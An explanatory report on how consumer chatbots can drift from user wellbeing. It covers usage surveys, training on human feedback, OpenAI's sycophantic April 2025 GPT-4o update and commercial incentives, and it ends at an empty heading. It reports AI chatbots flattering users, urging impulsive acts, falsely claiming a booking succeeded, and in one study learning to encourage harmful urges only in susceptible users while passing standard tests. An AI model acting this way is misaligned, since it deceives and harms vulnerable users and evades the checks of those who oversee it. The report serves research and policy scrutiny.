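# How outside standards and pressure can align consumer AI products with user wellbeing

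## What does it mean for an AI product to be good for its users?

Consumer AI products are programs that companies offer directly to the public. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to produce new text. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. People ask these products for facts, recipes and computer code, and many also ask what to do about a failing marriage or a bad night. A product that works well or sells well is not necessarily good for the people who use it, and much of the argument over regulating chatbots is about this difference.

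### The products and who uses them

An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Its maker sells it as a tool, but users also talk to it about their personal problems. A companion chatbot serves as a friend, partner or confidant, either because a company designed it for that, as with Replika, or because the user treats it that way. A personal agent acts for the user, for instance by sending email or buying things through accounts the user has connected. The operator is the company that offers any of these products to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model.

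The line between assistants and companions is blurred, and US state laws draw it in different places. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, rejects the distinction as a basis for policy. It argues that the risks come from the language model and from design features, such as human-like manners and techniques for prolonging a conversation, and that these occur under either label.

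OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. In late February, it had counted 900 million weekly users. The number of people who use chatbots for advice or companionship is harder to measure, because estimates depend heavily on what people are asked.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. The most common use is looking things up, at 42% of adults, while 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five use them for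 emotional support.

Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gave a far larger figure, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Most of the gap seems to come from the definition. The center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which two-thirds of the group had used it for. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. The survey also lends some support to the Virginia commission's view of labels, since 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service known for its role-playing characters (though the question covered use for any purpose).

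*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. That November, the research organisation RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 a broader question, whether they had gone to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (RAND, 2026) found that 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year earlier and about equal to the share who had received professional counselling. Of those who had sought such advice, 63% had told nobody.

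The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, as have 77% of teenagers. These usage figures come from Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a national survey of 1,211 children by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that nearly three in five students use AI when sad, stressed or lonely. But all 5,500 students attended schools enrolled in the foundation's own programmes, so the sample is not nationally representative.

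Surveys that reach beyond the United States show the same pattern, with larger numbers. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of 3,800 people surveyed, aged 11 to 25, had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*.

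### Three things a product can serve

A product can give users what they click on or rate highly now, what they would endorse if they had the relevant facts and time to think, or what makes their lives go better over the following months. These are often the same, as with a correct answer about a train time. They are most likely to differ when the subject is personal.

The reply a user likes in the moment, the reply he endorses on reflection and the reply that does him good can all be different. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother over the care of their father, and tells a chatbot about it late at night. If the chatbot says that his brother is selfish and that he is right to be furious, he gives it a thumbs-up. If it instead sets out his brother's probable side and spends an hour helping him draft a message, he comes back for more most evenings, and when asked a week later, he sincerely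 says this is the kind of help he wants. If it suggests in three sentences that he ring his brother in the morning, he finds the reply curt, both that night and a week later. But if the call would have mended things, and six months of drafting have taken the place of any conversation between the brothers, then the suggestion to call is the reply that would have done him good.

It could have turned out differently. Some brothers are best left alone, and we can't tell from the man's message whether his is one of them. A single conversation therefore can't show long-run benefit. Measuring that requires following many people over time and comparing them with similar people who used a different version of the product or none at all. Reflective endorsement is easier to measure, but somebody still has to ask users for it. Operators can collect clicks, ratings and return visits with almost no effort,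 since their own systems record them continuously.

The surveys give some idea of how far apart these measures can be. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this may owe more to the chatbots' tendency to flatter than to the quality of their advice. The survey did not check the advice or its results, so this is conjecture, but it is a good reason not to treat a helpfulness rating as a measure of help. Among the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice and 35% said that their bot at times agrees with them too much, so some must hold both opinions.

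People also use AI products without enjoying them much. Only 11% of the teenagers who use AI told Common Sense Media that they enjoy it "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. The gap may be harmless, since, as the Youth AI Safety Institute points out, people do not love word processors either. A finding from a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey is harder to explain away: 49% of adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, said that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. However, respondents were judging the effect on people in general, and some may think chatbots are bad for others but fine for themselves.

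### What wellbeing is, and how researchers score it

Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes for that person over time. Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three families. In hedonist accounts, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience one likes. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. In preference accounts, a life goes well when people get what they want, and most versions count only the wants that would survive full information and calm thought. These accounts are hard to apply when the product being assessed has shaped the wants, as months of daily conversation with a chatbot might. In objective-list accounts, some things, such as friendship, knowledge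 and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The difficulty is deciding who writes the list and what right a company or legislature has to apply it to an adult who disagrees.

The choice between theories of wellbeing affects whether a product counts as good for its users. For example, a widower might be happier since he began talking to a companion chatbot every evening, and defend the habit to anyone, but have stopped seeing his friends. A hedonist will probably consider the chatbot a success, and so will a preference theorist, unless the habit has distorted the widower's judgment. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself will count the time he no longer spends with friends as a loss.

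Researchers mostly avoid the dispute by measuring narrower things. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured only four outcomes, each with a questionnaire from earlier research. For loneliness, people rate how often they lack company or feel left out. For socialisation, the study used James Lubben's 1988 scale for work with older people, which counts the relatives and friends a person hears from regularly and could call on for help. The emotional dependence scale comes from research on dependence between people, and the problematic use scale covers signs known from studies of compulsive internet use, such as failing to cut down.

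These scales do not all measure the same idea of a good life. The widower might score well on loneliness, which is a feeling, but badly on Lubben's scale, which is a count of people. All four scales also rely on what people report about themselves, and they leave a good deal out. For example, if a chatbot's flattery led a user to put his savings into a hopeless business, his scores could be ordinary until the money ran out.

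### Engagement, sycophancy, dependence and manipulation

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by time spent, messages sent or daily return visits. It can be as high for a student working through a physics course as for someone who cannot stop using the product.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. A model can validate a grieving person's feelings without sacrificing accuracy by saying that grief is natural. But telling the man in the example that his brother is simply selfish would be sycophantic, because the model has only one side's evidence.

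Researchers use "emotional dependence" to mean feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it, which is more than being fond of it. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Even the 24% may include many people who would only be disappointed.

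Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Making someone feel guilty for leaving a conversation is closer to manipulation than giving him good reasons to stay, which is persuasion. People disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, a chatbot may be incapable of it, and any accusation must rest on what the company meant to do. Otherwise, a chatbot manipulates its users if its training happened to produce guilt-inducing goodbyes, even though no engineer planned them. Policy writers also use the related term "dark patterns", which JCOTS defines as deceptive and manipulative design features that put user engagement above user wellbeing.

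### How a chatbot learns from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word (more exactly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. At this stage it can continue any passage plausibly, but it converses poorly and may answer a question with five more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations in which people have written good replies.

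The next stage matters most for wellbeing. The model produces two or more replies to the same request, and a human rater marks which is better. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for this work on InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. From many thousands of such comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a score, r. They fit the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts how often a rater would prefer one to the other:

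P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher it is about 73%, and with two points about 88%.

Finally, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with, because without it the chatbot tends to end up producing odd, poorly written text that scores well. The score, called the reward signal, can also come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press, or from another AI model that grades replies against written principles. Before releasing a new version to everyone, a company may also run an A/B test, giving different groups of users different versions and comparing what they do.

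In this basic procedure, nobody learns what happened to the user. The rater sees a request and some replies, and judges them immediately. If raters or users like agreement, the model is rewarded for agreeing, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had become conspicuously flattering. Phang and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for the general case, in which a model raises its ratings by exploiting human social cues, for example by flattering or mirroring the user. Developers can add other things to the reward signal, including penalties for flattery, but they have to decide to do so and find a way to measure them.

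### Pressure from outside the company

Several kinds of outside pressure can influence that decision. Standards bodies and industry groups write voluntary standards. Legislatures pass statutes, regulators investigate and fine companies, and courts hear claims from users and bereaved families. Researchers and auditors test products or check whether companies meet stated requirements, while campaigners and journalists can make a practice embarrassing or expensive. Much of this pressure is recent. According to JCOTS, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. It recommends that Virginia legislate too, though it acknowledges there is little evidence so far that particular design features generally cause emotional harm.

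## How can a chatbot harm people when nobody intends it?

Training on human feedback can produce a chatbot that its makers do not want. The best documented case is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025. The company published a detailed account of what went wrong, and its employees later told reporters more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI revised its personality every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine the promising ones. The reward combines several weighted signals that cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them.

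OpenAI's April update combined fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not disclose how heavily it weighted each signal.

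Before launch, the new version generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, but none of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

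The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour fell short of its expectations. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

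*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred replies from the new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

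The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March. The company described its responses as "more balanced", and they probably were compared with HH. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost the gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

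### How a change of weights reverses the ranking

A new training signal can make a chatbot flatter users even if nobody asked for flattery. Suppose that training scores each reply on quality and on how much users like it, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores.

| Invented example | Quality | User rating | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
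| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, and which reply scores higher depends on how ratings and quality are weighted. If w is the weight on ratings and 1 − w the weight on quality, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4w. The candid reply scores higher until w reaches 0.375, and above that the flattering one does. An engineer who raised w from 0.3 to 0.4 might reasonably consider it a small adjustment, but training would now favour the flattering reply, even though neither the replies nor anybody's opinion of their quality had changed.

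*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes three chatbots that Meta trained and tested on real users. They differed only in the weight that training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live A/B test, the chatbot with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of 0, and the chatbot with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

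The most heavily optimised version also said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes in every message, because users often give a heart when they are ending a conversation. Ending conversations too early is not the usual worry about engagement, and the experiment did not measure harm. But it does show that training also picks up behaviour that happens to accompany the signal. The engineers identified this behaviour partly by reading the replies afterwards.

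In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how often reward models, which learn from human preferences, favour agreeing with users over correcting them. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an unfounded challenge to the answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so human feedback favoured correction on most of these prompts.

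They also proved what follows from such a gap. When training pressure is light, the share of replies that agree with the user changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where β is the strength of the pressure and p is the share of replies that agreed before this stage of training. If the model agreed half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If it agreed 1% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and the same bias in the reward moves it only a twenty-fifth as far. A model that is sure of its answer therefore barely drifts. This presumably leaves family quarrels more exposed than arithmetic, since there is seldom a fact for the model to be sure of.

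Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. They did not test this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. Feedback may not be the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether models are already sycophantic when they have only learned to predict text. One team found that they were, but a later check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result.

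### Ratings arrive before the consequences

Even an honest and careful rating can mislead if it comes too soon. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping chatbots with an AI model playing the customer. One was trained on feedback given right after the conversation, and the other on feedback given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the chatbots, for example for a television that had to have a certain resolution. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

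The chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once people knew what they had bought, and 64% regretted their decision. The other chatbot scored 3.69 and then 3.71, and 23% regretted their decision. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference and slightly preferred the worse product.

A user's immediate rating depends on what they expect to happen, and a chatbot can influence that expectation more easily than the outcome. For example, it can claim that a television has a feature it lacks. If users rate a simulated outcome instead, exaggeration no longer helps the chatbot's rating, because the outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed. This works well for televisions because the buyer soon finds out whether the claim was true. A man who has spent six months drafting messages to his brother with a chatbot may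 never find out in the same way, and a simulation of those six months would be far harder to trust.

### Learning to exploit a minority

Average ratings can rise while a few users come to harm, especially if those users like the replies that are hurting them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how serious this problem could become in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other AI models simulated the users and rated replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on these ratings.

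In one scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the model began to do so. The researchers then made the users more realistic, so that only 2% rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from background notes, which described them as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the notes did not mention gullibility.

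Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in the model that targeted the 2%. Adding conventional safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. In another scenario, the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that a travel booking had succeeded. When a second AI model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk the user out of the trip after a failed booking.

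These results show what can happen in scenarios that the researchers chose because they expected trouble. The users were simulated, the models were small ones from 2024, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. A real user also doesn't come with a note about their character, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have something close to one.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up two years later, suggests that the information a model has about its users matters a great deal. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a small model to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. They varied, from none to half, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote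 on who was at fault.

Before training, the model told about 34% of the posters at fault that they were in the right. Training without validation-seekers left this rate unchanged, and each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three to four points. The model could still distinguish posters at fault from the others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group. Asking to be told if they were wrong barely helped posters at fault. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

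When Zhang and colleagues instead told the model during training what each user wanted, the results mostly matched those of the 2024 experiment. The model almost always sided with users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other users less often than before. So users who want validation bear most of the harm if the model can recognise them; otherwise the harm is spread across all users. The usual tests for sycophancy and empathy again didn't detect the change.

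Zhang's team also compared publicly released empathetic models with the models they were built from. Five of the six usable empathetic models were more likely than their originals to side with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one laboratory setup. However, a prediction that the team had registered in advance for two of the models held for only one. Neither experiment involved real users, and Meta's live test did not sort people by how susceptible they were. The operator of a commercial chatbot is best placed to check whether it has learned this kind of targeting.

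### Memory, long conversations and unplanned uses

OpenAI said of the April update that memory had sometimes worsened sycophancy, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments found that memory increased sycophancy in several models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without information from those conversations. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

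Summarising old conversations may be part of the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when the models simply read the old conversations. It traced much of the increase to the step that extracts what to remember. One proposed remedy is to include the chatbot's side of the conversation. The summaries may have kept the user's mistaken belief and lost the correction.

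In August 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the safety training "may degrade". People who talk to a chatbot for hours may therefore get the weakest protection. Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations, each of which looks harmless.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's latest response, which includes temporary notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not publish the baseline rates, so it is hard to know how often the model still fails. The notes also complicate the case against memory, which may make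 a chatbot flatter its user more but is needed to detect that he is getting worse from one conversation to the next.

Some harm comes from uses the product was not designed for. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus" and that it had seen less of this use a year before. Its safety tests reflected that, and the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also tested replies about suicide and health. These tests could easily miss a case in which the chatbot encouraged a sincere user's bad decision.

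When people use a product in a way its maker didn't plan for, correcting the product can hurt them too. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, describes users who saw the model as a particular individual. One had a companion called Rui, and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". These users experienced the switch to a safer model as a bereavement. They had not agreed to it, and OpenAI had not planned for it when it built a general assistant.

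### What OpenAI had foreseen

No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted to harm users. But the harm was foreseeable, because people inside the company had been discussing the risk for five years.

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's language model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety and policy staff looked into the app as its use grew rapidly during the pandemic. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes replied with detailed guidance. Some employees thought working with Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies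 eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

Outside researchers had published similar concerns. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that people might place too much trust in chatbots that seem human, and gave the example of an anxious user asking for a therapist or a friend. It classed this as an anticipated risk whose likelihood needed more study. OpenAI's own safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), noted that early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". It also warned that a chatbot that remembers details about people could lead to over-reliance and dependence, and promised further study.

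By February 2025 the company also had a written policy, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how its models should behave. Its goals include preventing serious harm to users, and the company has said that the document explicitly discourages sycophancy. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, the company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of distress, so it could not tell how common such cases were.

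Ignoring a warning can amount to negligence, which does not require intent to harm. In common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. To decide whether a company breached its duty, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done, given what the defendant knew or should have known. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a rough formula, under which a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

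A general warning that people may grow attached to chatbots counts for little under this test, because it applies to every release and a company that stopped for it would never release anything. A warning about a particular version from the staff whose job is to judge its manner counts for more, especially if checking it would take little effort. OpenAI could have held HH back for a few weeks while it built a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

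In OpenAI's defence, the other results were good, the company reversed its decision within days, and the testers' complaint was, by OpenAI's own account, vague. The disagreement about the Slack channel matters because, if the three employees are right, OpenAI released the model despite a specific warning about sycophancy, which makes the launch harder to excuse.

Keeping GG in use after the rollback is more troubling than launching HH. Within a week of restoring GG, OpenAI had publicly linked sycophancy to risks for mental health and emotional over-reliance, and its chief executive had acknowledged that more than one recent update was sycophantic. The company also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, which suggests that it considered this precaution practical. In its defence, an older model would have been worse at maths, science and coding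 for hundreds of millions of people, and nobody had measured how much harm GG was doing. This defence has merit, but it weakens the longer a company has reason to measure the harm and doesn't.

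## Why do developers' incentives pull away from user wellbeing?

In early 2025 OpenAI was closely tracking how often people came back, but it was not searching conversations for signs of distress. Most companies would have done the same, because returning customers bring in money. Companies can make money from chatbots in several ways, some of which suit users better than others.

### What each source of income rewards

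According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company relies on consumer subscriptions, advertising, services for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who use its models. Meta plans to add commissions on purchases.

Subscriptions give a company the least reason to keep people talking. ChatGPT's monthly plans have ranged from $8 to $200. Within a plan's limits, a subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, while every reply uses computing power that OpenAI pays for. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the journalist Alex Heath in August 2025 that OpenAI had no "particular incentive" to maximise the time people spend in the product, because people who like it subscribe and "there's no other angle there" (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*).

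But companies do earn more when subscribers renew, and people may renew because a product is useful or because they would be distressed without it. When users protested that month at losing GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, which gave people attached to that model a reason to pay, whatever the company intended.

Turley's description of the business soon went out of date. In the same interview, he said that maybe ChatGPT "just isn't an ads-y product", though he would not rule advertising out (*The head of ChatGPT won't rule out adding ads*). Five months later, OpenAI announced it would test ads on adult users of its free and cheapest plans in the United States. By October 2026, ChatGPT was showing ads in 83 countries for more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief,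 Sarah Friar, put annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). An annualised figure scales up recent sales to a full year, so a few busy days can inflate it.

Unlike subscriptions, advertising earns OpenAI more when people use ChatGPT more, since more conversations mean more places to put an ad. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a later version in which a language model infers what the user wants from several messages and advertisers bid for the space. Free users can refuse ads, but then they get fewer messages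 a day.

OpenAI has set limits on advertising in ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and that advertisers will not see conversations, and adds, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bar ads from conversations that show emotional dependence, loneliness, grief or relationship distress. If the automated checks work, OpenAI earns no advertising revenue from these conversations, which removes the most direct incentive to keep a lonely person talking. A weaker incentive remains, because someone who opens ChatGPT every evening for comfort will probably also use it to choose a hotel, and that conversation can carry ads.

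*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises a separate worry that developers might train a model to bring in advertising revenue, and users could then no longer trust it to put accuracy first. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI does this. The company reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is only mildly reassuring because people would keep trusting a chatbot if they could not detect changes in its answers.

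### Agents that shop

With personal agents, the conflict affects users' spending more directly. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and within six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that a quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. Muse's basic service is free, but Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American.

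A company that makes its money from commissions earns nothing when its agent talks someone out of buying a television. If some sellers pay higher fees than others, the company also has a reason to steer users towards them. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, observes that agents of this kind, if they work, end up "standing between you and everything you buy". Meta's fees were still only planned in October, so this is a concern about how Muse may behave in future rather than evidence of how it behaves now.

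OpenAI's Dots agents are so far available only on paid plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. This feature suits a subscription business because the saving gives users a reason to renew. A business that takes a cut of sales has much less reason to build it. But Dots may not always depend on subscriptions. Altman told reporters to expect "a mass-market [product] for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI already uses advertising to support free access to ChatGPT.

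### Return rates and the Code Orange

Investors also reward growth, often long before a company makes a profit. OpenAI's valuation had reached $500 billion by late 2025, and it needed billions more for chips, data centres and staff. The venture capital firm a16z recommends judging AI companies by how many of their customers at three months are still customers at twelve, because people who were only curious have left by the third month. It cites ChatGPT as a rare case in which lapsed users return as the product improves.

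Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 Turley's team at OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to start tracking how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial among colleagues used to judging their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure, and they counted in favour of the flattering update that OpenAI launched that month.

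OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents these rates as a sign of usefulness. It says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also says OpenAI tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A company with a target for return visits has no reason to prolong a conversation, but it does have a reason to build a habit, even if the habit doesn't help the user.

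In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", the middle level on OpenAI's scale of urgency. Four employees described the announcement to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant adding at least 10 million.

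That month OpenAI announced that it would let ChatGPT have more "personality" and allow erotica for verified adults, Gizmodo reported. In December Altman declared a "code red". Quartz reported that he wanted better personalisation, more speed and reliability, and answers to a wider range of questions, while Google's Gemini was catching up in quality.

The Code Orange shows that the head of ChatGPT saw the safer model's weaker appeal as an urgent commercial problem. Two months earlier, he had told Heath that usage looked good after the safer model's launch, so the pressure seems to have come at least partly from rivals. This doesn't prove that the growth target caused OpenAI to loosen its restrictions. Altman's stated reason was that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and a faster, more reliable chatbot could win users without harming anyone.

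### Why the market may not correct the problem

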